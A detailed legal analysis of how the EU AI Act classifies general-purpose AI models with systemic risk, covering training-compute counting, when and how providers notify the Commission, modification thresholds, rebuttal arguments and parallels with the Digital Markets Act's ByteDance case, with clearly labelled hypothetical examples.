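A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In its short formula, the AI Office counted only the parameters active in each pass, which suits this design. Elsewhere in the same working paper, it described mixture-of-experts as a way of combining smaller models and told providers to add up the compute used to train each one. That method fits a model assembled from parts that were already trained, but developers usually train the experts together.

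The Commission dropped both passages. Its short formula now uses all parameters and applies only to dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the provider has to count the operations actually performed or estimate them from hardware usage. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Wrongly applying the short formula to all the parameters would give 9 × 10^25, 20 times as much.

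Erben and colleagues ask whether ten finished models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP and then joined into one mixture-of-experts model, should count as 10^26 FLOP. They would count only the largest component's compute, because joining models adds less capability than the total compute suggests, though they concede that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission's rule on existing weights suggests that the full 10^26 would count.

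Training compute is harder to count when a provider merges models built from the same base model. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with 5 × 10^23 FLOP each, and merges them. Counting the base once gives 9 × 10^24, below the threshold, while counting it for each version gives 1.7 × 10^25, above it. Erben and colleagues would count it once. The Commission does not address the point, but counting the same computation twice would be hard to reconcile with a rule about how much compute contributed to the model.

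### Objections to the exclusions

The experts object to exclusions in general mainly because logs of chip use record how hard the chips worked but not which technique they were working on. To subtract one technique from a hardware-based estimate, a provider would need to run it on separate machines, which could slow training. Erben and colleagues therefore advised against excluding specific techniques, although their own rules leave out the training of auxiliary models and all failed experiments. Under the Commission's wording, providers "need not" include the listed items but may do so, which reduces the problem. A provider that includes them may overstate its total, but this matters only if the model is close to the threshold.

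Erben and colleagues also expect any fixed definition to reward designs that satisfy its wording but avoid its purpose. They warn against exempting training meant to make a model safer, because such training often makes the model more capable too. The Commission did not exempt it. The Commission excludes red-teaming from the count because it only diagnoses the model, but includes any later training that fixes the faults.

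The Commission was stricter on synthetic data than its experts. Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic data, because a developer can store the data and train other models on it, like human-written text. They acknowledged that Recital 111 names synthetic data generation, which made a complete exclusion difficult. The Commission excluded only the compute used to generate public synthetic data, reasoning that such data may be indistinguishable from other public material.

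If a 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens and the provider keeps the best trillion, generating all 10 trillion takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, most of the way to the threshold. If the same data is public, none of this compute counts. Read literally, the exclusion would also let a provider leave out the compute for its own data set by publishing it, though competitors could then use the data. A provider that buys a private data set may not know which model produced the data or how many samples the seller rejected. In April the AI Office had expressly allowed reasonable estimates in such cases, but the final text has only the general freedom to choose a method and the 30% margin.

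The Commission gives no reason for leaving out parent and auxiliary models. Erben and colleagues suggest that auxiliary models are left out because nobody can reliably work out how much of the compute spent on a reward model ends up as better performance in the model it helps to train. Parent models are probably left out because counting their compute would give absurd results for small models. A 1-billion-parameter model distilled from one of the largest would start with its parent's total and fall under the presumption, however limited its abilities.

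Some respondents wanted a way to avoid counting compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a stakeholder statement in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute "for now" as a better measure than the volume of data, partly because providers already have to track it to report energy use. It also calls for an alternative test based on capabilities. The AI Office had called benchmarks too immature to classify general-purpose models reliably, and the final text says only that the Commission may take them into account later.

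## July 2025: when and how a provider must notify

Under Article 52(1), the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets that condition or when "it becomes known" that it will. The Digital Omnibus did not change this wording. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online text of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows no amendment. Most of the practical detail comes from the Guidelines, which appeared fifteen days before the duty to notify took effect.

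### When the two weeks start

A provider must notify "without delay" and within two weeks at the latest, so one that has finished its estimate and has nothing left to check should not wait two weeks to send it.

The European Commission reads "becomes known" broadly. A provider must notify before training ends if it can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. Because developers know their computing budget in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute and notify if either exceeds the threshold.

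The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes this as a duty to notify "prior to training the model". That is slightly stricter than the Guidelines, which require the estimate before the training run but give the provider up to two weeks after the estimate to notify. A company that finished its estimate the day before training began could notify during the run.

If a provider's best estimate is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, the chance of crossing it is close to even. The Commission asks such a provider only to monitor, but it is hard to call the model unlikely to cross. Notifying early is safer, and it does not by itself put the model in the stricter class, which depends on whether the model meets the condition.

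Monitoring continues after release because a provider's later versions of a model count as the same model. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore crosses the threshold if its provider trains it with another 2 × 10^24. This later training should count even if a provider objects that Recital 111 covers only computation used "prior to deployment", because it takes place before the new version is deployed. The instruction to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle would also have little point if later training did not count.

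### What the provider sends, and how

Under Article 52(1), a notification must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". The European Commission takes this to mean, in particular, the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures (e.g. 2.3 × 10^25) and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information. If the estimate has a 30% margin of error, the second figure is not reliable.

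The list does not include benchmark results, a safety plan or a release date. Information about capabilities matters if the provider wants to argue that its model is an exception. Under the Act, the provider presents that argument with its notification.

The Commission's guidance on notification does not mention sending a corrected figure when a provider's forecast of training compute turns out to be wrong. For a model far above the threshold, a correction would not change the classification. The AI Office can ask for the model's technical documentation, which must cover the computational resources used in training.

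Providers must send the notification through EU SEND, a platform for confidential document exchange, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the Guidelines. Providers also use EU SEND for requests for reassessment, serious incident reports and the safety documents that the Code of Practice calls for. Companies that have not signed the Code use it to report how they intend to comply. Another Commission page still gives an e-mail address for notifications and says the AI Office has practical guidance available.

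### One model from planning to release

An imaginary American company plans to sell a language model in the EU and reserves 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train it. At the rate calculated earlier, the chips perform about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day. All dates in this example are in 2026.

| Date | What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The company reserves the chips for 60 days. | Estimate the total before the run starts. |
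| 2 February | Its engineers finish the estimate: 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^24 for later training, or 3.0 × 10^25 in all. | Notify without delay, and by 16 February at the latest. |
| 23 February | The large pre-training run begins. | The model's lifecycle starts, but the model has not yet crossed the threshold. |
| 18 March | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP. | Begin complying with the Article 55 duties, including risk assessment and cybersecurity. |
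| 24 April | Pre-training ends and fine-tuning follows. | Continue the Article 55 duties. |
| 1 July | The company releases the model in the EU through an API. | Have its EU representative, documentation, copyright policy and public training summary in place. |
| 2 August | The Commission's power to impose fines begins. | Be fully compliant, or risk a fine. |

The February deadline is open to challenge. Running those chips for sixty days implies about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission could argue that the company could foresee this total on 12 January and that the deadline was therefore 26 January. The Guidelines set only the latest date for the estimate, which is the start of the run. They contain no rule on whether a signed reservation for chips starts the two weeks. A company can hardly delay the deadline by putting off the calculation, but a reservation is weaker evidence if the chips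 might be used for several models.

The Article 55 duties also have two possible start dates under the Guidelines. In one passage, the European Commission requires risk assessment throughout the model's lifecycle, which starts with the training run on 23 February. In another, it says that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets a condition for systemic-risk classification, which here is 18 March. The table uses the second date because that passage deals directly with when the duties begin. In practice, a company that has already notified would be wise to comply from the start of the run, since it cannot set up security for a training cluster at short notice three weeks in.

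The company may also have to send the February notification itself. EU SEND accepts documents from authorised representatives, but the Act requires a company outside the EU to appoint one only before it places the model on the market.

Now suppose the company had planned a run of only 20 days, or about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with no later training. It would have had nothing to notify in February. On 9 March, it decides to extend the run to 25 days, which brings the total to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks start with that decision, so the deadline is 23 March. If the company counted from 18 March, the day the model crossed the threshold, it would set the deadline at 1 April, nine days too late.

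### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that modifies another provider's model must notify only if it becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third criterion is an indicative sign of this. The criterion is in paragraph 63 of the July text, although the text's footnotes on notification refer to paragraph 60.

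The Commission set the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute, not a fixed number of FLOP, because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Under the short formula for dense models, a third of the compute corresponds to a third of the training tokens, so the threshold for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens is 5 trillion, whether the model has 70 billion parameters or 400 billion. A fixed number would have let developers modify small models far more than large ones before becoming new providers.

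If a modifier cannot reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original model's training took, and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for any other general-purpose model.

This fallback is usually stricter than a third of the original model's training compute. A company modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP may use up to 10^25 FLOP if it knows the original figure, but only about 3.3 × 10^24 if it does not. The fallback is more generous for a model that the Commission has designated despite a small training run. If the original was trained with 10^24 FLOP, the fallback is ten times the true third.

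A systemic-risk model modified beyond the modification threshold is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission under Article 52(1) and provide the same information as any other provider. The modifier's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. The Commission states no such limit for the Article 55 duties. It justifies imposing them on the modifier by saying that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large change would alter the risks.

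When a model is fine-tuned through the original provider's API, the Commission decides case by case who modified it. An important factor may be who controls the model's weights.

The one-third criterion matters even though it is rarely met, because a model built on existing weights inherits the compute used to train them. Without the criterion, a small firm that fine-tuned a systemic-risk model for a week might have to notify, since its model would have well over 10^25 FLOP behind it. But the criterion can also leave a model above 10^25 FLOP that no company clearly has to notify. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24. The modification exceeds a third of the original compute and the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the company must notify even though neither it nor the original developer spent 10^25 itself. If it adds only 2.5 × 10^24, the total is still 1.05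 × 10^25, but the modification falls short of a third. Neither company then clearly has to notify, unless the Commission finds the change significant despite the indicative one-third figure.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

### A duty that starts before the model is on the market

The February notification in the example is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. Articles 3(3) and 3(63) define both the provider and the general-purpose AI model by reference to market placement. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as leaving planning, pre-training and post-training outside the Act. Taken literally, these provisions mean that on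 2 February the company was not yet a provider, did not yet have a general-purpose AI model and was carrying out an activity the Act does not regulate.

The best answer is in Article 52(1), which expressly covers a condition that a model has not yet met. An objector can read those words as covering only a model already on the market that its provider is still training. But that reading is difficult to reconcile with Recital 112, under which providers are expected to know "before the training is completed" whether a model will meet the condition. A recital cannot override an article, but this one explains the article's wording without contradicting it.

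*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum written at Apollo Research, distinguishes whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company from what a provider owes before releasing a model that the Act does cover. Article 55 already imposes such pre-release duties.

The European Commission resolves the tension by making the duty depend on the company's plans. In its FAQ, it tells providers to notify "when developing a model with systemic risk", and describes the models concerned as those "to be placed on the EU market". This works for a company that intends to sell its model, and it leaves out a model trained purely for research. But a company that has not decided on a European release could argue that its duty begins only once it decides, perhaps months after training.

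If the objectors are right, the two weeks in the example start with the release on 1 July and end on 15 July, five months after the Commission's deadline. The notice would reach the authorities after the public had the model, which defeats the purpose of early warning. The Commission's reading therefore seems better, though the literal argument from Article 2(8) is serious enough that a provider accused of notifying late would surely make it. A court is most likely to face the question after a release, when nobody can dispute that the company is a provider and the only issue is when the two weeks began.

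The Act is less clear about models that a company keeps for its own use. According to Recital 97, a provider that builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues from this that the Act could cover an unreleased model inside a company's internal tools, and adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker models but not those built on the strongest ones.

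However, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo treats whether internal use is included as an open question. Even if it is, the words "in the Union" seem to exclude a laboratory that uses its model only at its offices in California.

### Frontier models below the threshold

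Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify when its model meets the capability condition, and training compute only creates a presumption that it does. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act the same way. So on the wording alone, a provider whose model is as capable as the best in the world must notify even if training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission takes a narrower view in two footnotes to the Guidelines. Until a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks, it recognises only two triggers for notification: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and modifying a model with high-impact capabilities beyond the one-third compute threshold. Because both triggers are measured in compute, a developer that built a frontier model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify.

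This does not fit well with the rest of the Commission's material. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, a model enters the stricter class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must comply from that moment. The developer with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to assess risks, report incidents and provide cybersecurity for a model that it did not have to tell the Commission about. According to the short, non-binding summary above the Commission's online text of Article 52, providers notify when a model meets "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities", which suggests that either is enough.

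The narrow trigger does have a practical justification, because every developer can count its own compute. To know that its model matches "the most advanced" ones, a company would have to compare it with its competitors' best models, using tests that the Commission has yet to specify. Two weeks is a short time for that, and penalizing a company for getting it wrong would be harsh.

The Commission gets no automatic warning about models that the presumption misses. Distillation is an obvious way to produce such a model, since the compute used to train the parent model does not count towards the smaller model's total. The presumption may also miss specialised science models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-generating model that took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. Designation,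 however, depends on the Commission or the scientific panel noticing the model.

A provider in this position is unlikely to be fined for not notifying, because it would be hard to call a company negligent for relying on the Guidelines' footnotes. However, the footnotes do not bind the Court of Justice, and the literal wording of Article 52(1) favours notification. A developer that believes its model is at the frontier can remove the doubt by notifying anyway, but it would then be telling the Commission that it also owes the Article 55 duties.

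## July 2025: arguing that a model above the threshold has no systemic risk

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold, Article 52(2) allows it to include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". Under Article 52(3), if the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not shown that the model presents no systemic risk, the Commission must reject them and the model is classified as a systemic-risk model.

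These two paragraphs do not list acceptable evidence or set a deadline for the Commission's answer, and they cover rejection but not acceptance. The Commission's Guidelines fill most of these gaps, partly with rules from the Digital Markets Act (DMA) that companies had already disputed in court.

### Two arguments under one clause

As worded, Article 52(2) covers a provider whose model has high-impact capabilities. The provider concedes that its model is among the most capable but argues that it poses no systemic risk. This can be called the risk argument.

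Many providers would rather argue that their model used a lot of computation but is not especially capable. The European Commission also allows this argument. It reasons that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present the risk. In effect, this restores the test that the Spanish Presidency proposed in October 2023 and dropped in November.

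The Commission's reading stretches the word "although" in Article 52(2), but the alternative is worse, because the threshold would work as a fixed rule if a provider could not dispute the presumption of capability itself.

A provider can support the capability argument with test scores. The risk argument is harder to support, because the provider has to prove that the model poses no systemic risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Nothing prevents a provider from making both arguments, with the risk argument as a fallback.

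### Showing that a model is behind the frontier

The provider bears the burden of proof. It should send the Commission whatever it knows at the time of notification about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters and training examples, data curation, training techniques, input and output types, expected use of tools and expected context length (how much text the model can read at once).

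This is far more than an ordinary notification requires, and the extra detail lets the Commission check the scores. A low result on a coding test is weaker evidence if the provider tested the model without the tools it will have in use, and a forecast depends on its assumptions about data and architecture. A provider that contests the classification therefore has to disclose much of what competitors would most like to know, though the Commission must respect business secrecy.

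The Commission then asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, how well that compute indicates that the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, and anything else that affects the model's capabilities.

A provider just above the threshold can also argue that its compute estimate may be too high. For example, if it estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with a 30% margin of error, it can notify the Commission as a precaution and explain that the true figure may be below the threshold. It can add that, even if the figure is above the threshold, the model's capabilities do not pose systemic risk.

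The Commission does not state how many models count as "the most advanced" for this comparison, so a provider whose model ranks tenth in the world cannot tell whether it is one of them. Nor does the Commission explain whether a model must match the leaders in every respect or only in one, which leaves the status of a model that is mediocre at mathematics and excellent at chemistry unclear. Because systemic risk can come from a single dangerous ability, a careful provider would show that its model trails the leaders in every area where serious harm is plausible, and not rely on average performance.

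### A capable model without systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the Union market through reach or harm, and the potential to spread along the value chain. If capability alone were enough, Article 52(2), read literally, would have no purpose. The Commission accepts that capable models only "typically" present systemic risks.

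Some scholars go further and consider it a mistake to link capability to systemic risk. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh start from finance, where the term means the breakdown of an entire system rather than one of its parts. A bank is systemically important because of what its failure would do to other banks. For AI, they propose looking for four things: the scale and scope of the expected damage, collective harm greater than the sum of harm to individuals, potentially irreversible harm, and connections through which a failure can cascade. On this view, a small model deep inside critical infrastructure may be systemic, and a model that used enormous computation may not be if few institutions rely on it.

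The first half of that conclusion looks useful to a provider making the risk argument. Suppose a company has a model that matches the best in the world and plans to license it to three hospitals. It could argue that the model would have no reach and no long value chain, so its effects could not spread.

The statute makes this difficult. The exception must rest on the model's "specific characteristics", but the number of customers depends on the company's sales and could grow next month without any change to the model. A provider also often has to notify before release, when the model has no users or connections yet. The approach of Hacker and his co-authors therefore suits a regulator looking at a model already in use better than one that must decide in advance.

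Even so, reach is part of the legal definition, so the Commission could not simply ignore evidence about it. A technical limit on reach would be a stronger argument than a commercial one, because it would be a characteristic of the model. One example would be a model that could run only on one company's specialised hardware.

The Commission gives no example of a model that would succeed with the risk argument. The most likely candidate is perhaps a large model with a narrow kind of output, such as a video generator that matches the best of its type. Its provider would still have to address the disinformation risk from realistic fake footage.

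### Why safety measures do not count

The Commission does not regard existing or planned risk mitigations as suitable grounds for leaving the class, because in its view the model still poses systemic risks that the provider must continuously assess and reduce. The provider can, however, count these measures towards its duties under Article 55.

The structure of the Act supports the Commission's position. If successful mitigation took a model out of the class, it would also end the Article 55 duty to mitigate, and the provider could drop the measures that had justified the exemption. The Commission requires a provider to notify it again when the facts change substantially, which would cover a company that switched off its filters, but nobody would have been obliged to check before then whether the filters worked.

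The Act's wording supports the Commission's position less strongly. Article 52(2) does not distinguish between characteristics a model happens to have and those its developer built in for safety. The Act's definition of risk includes the probability of harm, so a measure that makes harm less likely reduces risk in that sense. When the Commission writes that a mitigated model "still poses systemic risks", it assumes the point a provider would dispute.

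Whether a safety measure counts as a characteristic of the model should depend on the measure. Filters that block dangerous answers and checks on who may use the API are separate from the model, and anyone who stole the model's parameters would have its full abilities. These measures are therefore not characteristics of the model, and the Commission is right to exclude them.

Removing advanced virology from the training data, by contrast, produces a model that knows much less virology, which is a characteristic of the model on any ordinary reading. The Commission itself lists data curation among the facts that bear on capability. It could therefore exclude this step as a mitigation or accept it as evidence of limited capability, depending on how the provider presented it.

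Training a model to refuse dangerous requests falls between these cases. The refusals are part of the model's parameters, but the dangerous knowledge usually remains, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals. The Commission's exclusion also makes sense here if what matters is whether the model still has the dangerous ability.

A provider that filtered its data should therefore present the filtering as part of the capability argument. This may not be enough, because a model without virology knowledge could still match the most capable models at hacking or persuasion, and the provider would have to address those abilities too.

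### What rejection and acceptance change

Sending arguments does not suspend any duties. Under the Guidelines, if the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the duties for systemic-risk models apply from when the model met the capability condition. For example, if a model crosses the threshold on 18 March and the Commission rejects the provider's arguments on 15 June, the provider should have been assessing risks and securing the model since 18 March. Before rejecting arguments, the Commission gives the provider a chance to respond to a draft decision.

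If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the model leaves the class and the duties end only from the date the Commission informs the provider. On the same dates, a company whose arguments the Commission accepted on 15 June would still have owed the duties for the previous 89 days.

The Guidelines are the only basis for this rule, since Article 52 does not cover acceptance. A provider that won the capability argument could fairly object to the rule, because once the Commission agrees that the model never had high-impact capabilities, it is hard to explain why the provider owed the duties in April. A provider that won the risk argument would have a weaker objection, because its model did meet the capability condition.

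The Commission can reply that providers would otherwise stop complying as soon as they submitted their arguments. But a provider that stopped and then had its arguments rejected would still be liable for the whole period, which is already a strong deterrent. On either view, the practical advice for providers is to comply until the Commission answers.

Acceptance is not permanent. The provider must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, if it learns that such a change is coming, or if it emerges that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reject the argument it had accepted. This could happen to any provider that keeps improving its model, because later versions count as the same model. For example, six months of reinforcement learning could make the scores in the original submission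 obsolete.

The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII, whose criteria include the number of users. A model that left the class because it was not very capable could return if millions of people came to use it.

### The same test in the Digital Markets Act

The DMA places special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms businesses use to reach customers. Under Article 3, a company is presumed to be a gatekeeper when it passes numerical thresholds, and it may rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The wording of Article 3(5) is close to that of Article 52(2) of the AI Act, and both use the terms "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally".

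The word "manifestly" appears in the DMA but not in Article 52 of the AI Act. The European Commission added it through the Guidelines. The Guidelines' sentence on the burden of proof also follows a DMA recital almost word for word. It even keeps the plural "quantitative thresholds", although Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets only one.

| | DMA, Article 3 | AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 |
|---|---|---|
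| What the presumption rests on | Size: company turnover or value, user numbers, and three years above the user thresholds | Cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP |
| Source of the exception | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's specific characteristics |
| "Manifestly" | In the law itself | Only in the Guidelines |
| If the arguments are strong | The Commission may open a market investigation | The Commission accepts them |
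| Time for the first decision | 45 working days | No deadline |
| When the duties start | After designation | When the model meets the condition, even while the Commission considers the arguments |

The main court ruling on the test is the *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). The General Court of the European Union hears challenges to Commission decisions before the Court of Justice does. The case concerned ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video platform TikTok. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, above the DMA's threshold of 45 million. ByteDance's EU turnover was below the threshold of EUR 7.5 billion, but its worldwide value exceeded the alternative threshold of EUR 75 billion.

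ByteDance notified the Commission in July 2023 and argued that it was not a gatekeeper because most of its value came from China and many TikTok users also used rival networks. The Commission rejected these arguments without an investigation and designated the company on 5 September 2023. The General Court dismissed ByteDance's challenge on 17 July 2024.

The court rejected ByteDance's argument that raising doubts about the presumption should be enough to make the Commission investigate. It held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard, under which the arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. But it also held that the DMA does not require a company to disprove the presumption conclusively.

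ByteDance had more success on the question of which evidence counts. The court held that a company may use arguments not expressed in figures, provided they relate directly to the presumption. It also refused to treat the examples in the DMA's recital as a complete list, because a complete list would have made one of the presumptions impossible to rebut. The court also found that the Commission was wrong to call ByteDance's low European turnover irrelevant, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a legal blog post on the later appeal. ByteDance still lost because it had not shown that it was unable to use its worldwide value to strengthen its position in Europe.

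ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. On 15 October, Advocate General Biondi recommended that the Court dismiss the appeal, as Rachieru reported in *TikTok, în conflict cu Comisia Europeană* (2026). An Advocate General's independent opinion does not bind the Court. The Court had not published a judgment by early December 2026.

Schrepel's *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026), a critical analysis by a competition law scholar, describes how Biondi restated the standard to require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi also concluded that the Commission must open an investigation once a company meets this standard, even though the DMA says it "may". The Court asked for advice on only some of the points in ByteDance's appeal, so the opinion does not cover them all.

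Several services have avoided designation. In 2023 the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its internet browser outright. It opened market investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and designated none of them. Wolters Kluwer notes that no service that reached an investigation had been designated, so passing the initial screening has been the decisive step.

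Opera, a rival browser maker, challenged the decision on Edge, arguing that Edge has a privileged position because Windows users must go through it to download another browser. The General Court rejected the challenge on 2 September 2026 and held that the Commission had not erred in accepting Microsoft's arguments (Stanciuc, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*, 2026). Edge had passed the threshold for user numbers, so the case confirms that a company can rebut a presumption without disputing the numbers.

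Facebook Marketplace also left the list, but through a different process. The Commission withdrew its designation, and the General Court annulled the designation a year later, in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

### How much of ByteDance applies to AI models

The ruling's approach to evidence should apply with little change. Expert assessments that bear on a model's capabilities would count alongside benchmark scores. Claims about its economic benefits would not count, just as the DMA excludes arguments about efficiency.

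A provider could also make an argument about compute that closely parallels ByteDance's failed argument about China. Suppose its total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but 8 × 10^24 of this went on generating synthetic text that it mostly threw away. By the General Court's reasoning, a provider arguing that this total is misleading must show both that the total has an unusual origin and that the model is less capable than would be expected from it.

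The high standard of proof is harder to transfer to the AI Act. The General Court based it on "exceptionally" and "manifestly" together, and the Act contains only the first word. According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate but kept the standard. If the Court of Justice agrees, the standard will rest mainly on "manifestly", which the Commission added to the AI Act's test through non-binding Guidelines. A provider could then argue that it need only meet the ordinary meaning of "sufficiently substantiated".

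That argument could backfire, because Article 52 also requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risk, which is a higher standard than manifestly calling a presumption into question. Under the DMA, meeting the lower standard leads to an investigation, in which the company can go on to prove its case. The AI Act has no investigation stage, so under the Guidelines meeting the lower standard is enough to rebut the presumption. In this respect the Commission's test may be easier for providers than the Act's own wording, and a court that rejected the test might replace it with a stricter one.

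It is also uncertain whether a provider can submit evidence late. The General Court would not let ByteDance use arguments in court that it had not made to the Commission, and Biondi would require all rebuttal material to come with the notification. Article 52(2) has the same words, "with its notification". This rule would be harsher under the AI Act, because the provider may have to notify before the model exists.

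### A model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP

A hypothetical South Korean company trained a language model for its home market in summer 2026. The model is dense, with 220 billion parameters, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives 6 × (220 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. On 2 November the company decides to sell it in the EU. If, as the Commission holds, the duty to notify depends on plans for the EU market, the company must notify by 16 November. In this example, the leading models used 30 times as much computation, and the invented scores are as follows.

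| Test (score out of 100) | Company's model | Leading models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 90 |
| Software tasks | 30 | 80 |
| Laboratory biology | 58 | 75 |

The company would make the capability argument, since its model trails the leading models on every test, and by a wide margin on two. The Commission treats the required level of capability as moving with the frontier, so the company need not compare its model with those of 2023. It would add that computation is weak evidence here, because the presumption rests on the assumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP is probably among the most advanced, which is doubtful when the leading models used 6 × 10^26.

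The Commission's best reply would start with the point that a company trying to leave the class benefits from low scores, so it has little reason to get the best out of its model during testing. Better prompts, tools or a few weeks of further training might close much of the gap. The Commission would then concentrate on biology, where the potential harm is severe. A score of 58 against 75 is a modest difference, and the company has to show that it is real.

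The Commission could also rely on the word "exceptionally". It could argue that if this company succeeds, so will almost every other company with a model slightly above the threshold, and successful rebuttals will no longer be exceptional. On this view, the proper solution would be to raise the threshold by delegated act. The company has a good answer, because Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. It would be odd if the Commission's delay in doing so made the rebuttal harder for a model that is plainly not at the frontier.

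On these facts the company has the better case, provided that outside testers reproduce the biology result with tools switched on. Without such a check, the biology score is the kind of "easily identifiable" weakness that Biondi had in mind. The company should not make the risk argument, since a model that can answer more than half of a set of laboratory biology questions is not obviously harmless.

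If the model attracted tens of millions of users in Europe, the Commission could also accept the company's arguments but still designate the model because of its reach.

### Arguing before the model exists

The Korean company has an advantage because its model is already finished. A company that plans from the start to sell in the EU has to notify based on its compute estimate and submit its arguments at the same time, so it can only forecast what the finished model will be like.

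The usual method, which the Commission mentions, is a scaling analysis. The developer trains a series of smaller models, records how their scores rise with computation and extends the trend to the planned size. This predicts the results of the main training run better than the later gains from reinforcement learning or new tools, which can account for much of a model's final ability on practical tasks.

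A second difficulty is that the Commission assesses whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". This fits the definition in Article 3(64), which refers to capabilities already "recorded" in other models. But it means the Commission compares a model that will be ready in several months with the current leading models.

Suppose the company had planned a European release and notified in May 2026, forecasting the same scores as in the table with an error of 10 points either way. In May the leading models score 78 in mathematics, 55 on software tasks and 66 in biology. The biology forecast runs from 48 to 68, so the model might match the leaders. The company can hardly show with a high degree of plausibility that it will not, so its argument would fail. By November the leaders have reached 75 in biology, and the company could win the argument with the same model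 because its entire forecast range is below that score.

Neither the Act nor the Guidelines provide for a second attempt at rebuttal once the real results are in. If the company's forecast of the model's capabilities was too low and the Commission accepted it, the company must notify again. If the forecast was too high, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

The company has two partial remedies. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so the company could ask it to wait for the finished model. The wait would be short, since ten thousand H100 chips at 50% utilisation would complete the 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 47 days, but the company would have to comply with the Article 55 duties from the day it crossed the threshold. The company could also send new results when the Commission shows it a draft rejection. It is doubtful that the Commission would have to consider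 them if the Court of Justice adopts Biondi's strict view of late evidence and applies it to the AI Act.

A company can also train in two stages. It plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, tests the resulting model and then decides whether to continue. If it continues, it notifies within two weeks of that decision and includes measured scores for a model already close to its final form. This is legitimate only if the decision is really open. If the company has reserved chips for both stages and told investors about the larger model, it could reasonably foresee from the start that it would cross the threshold, so its notification would be late.

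## Designation of a model by the Commission

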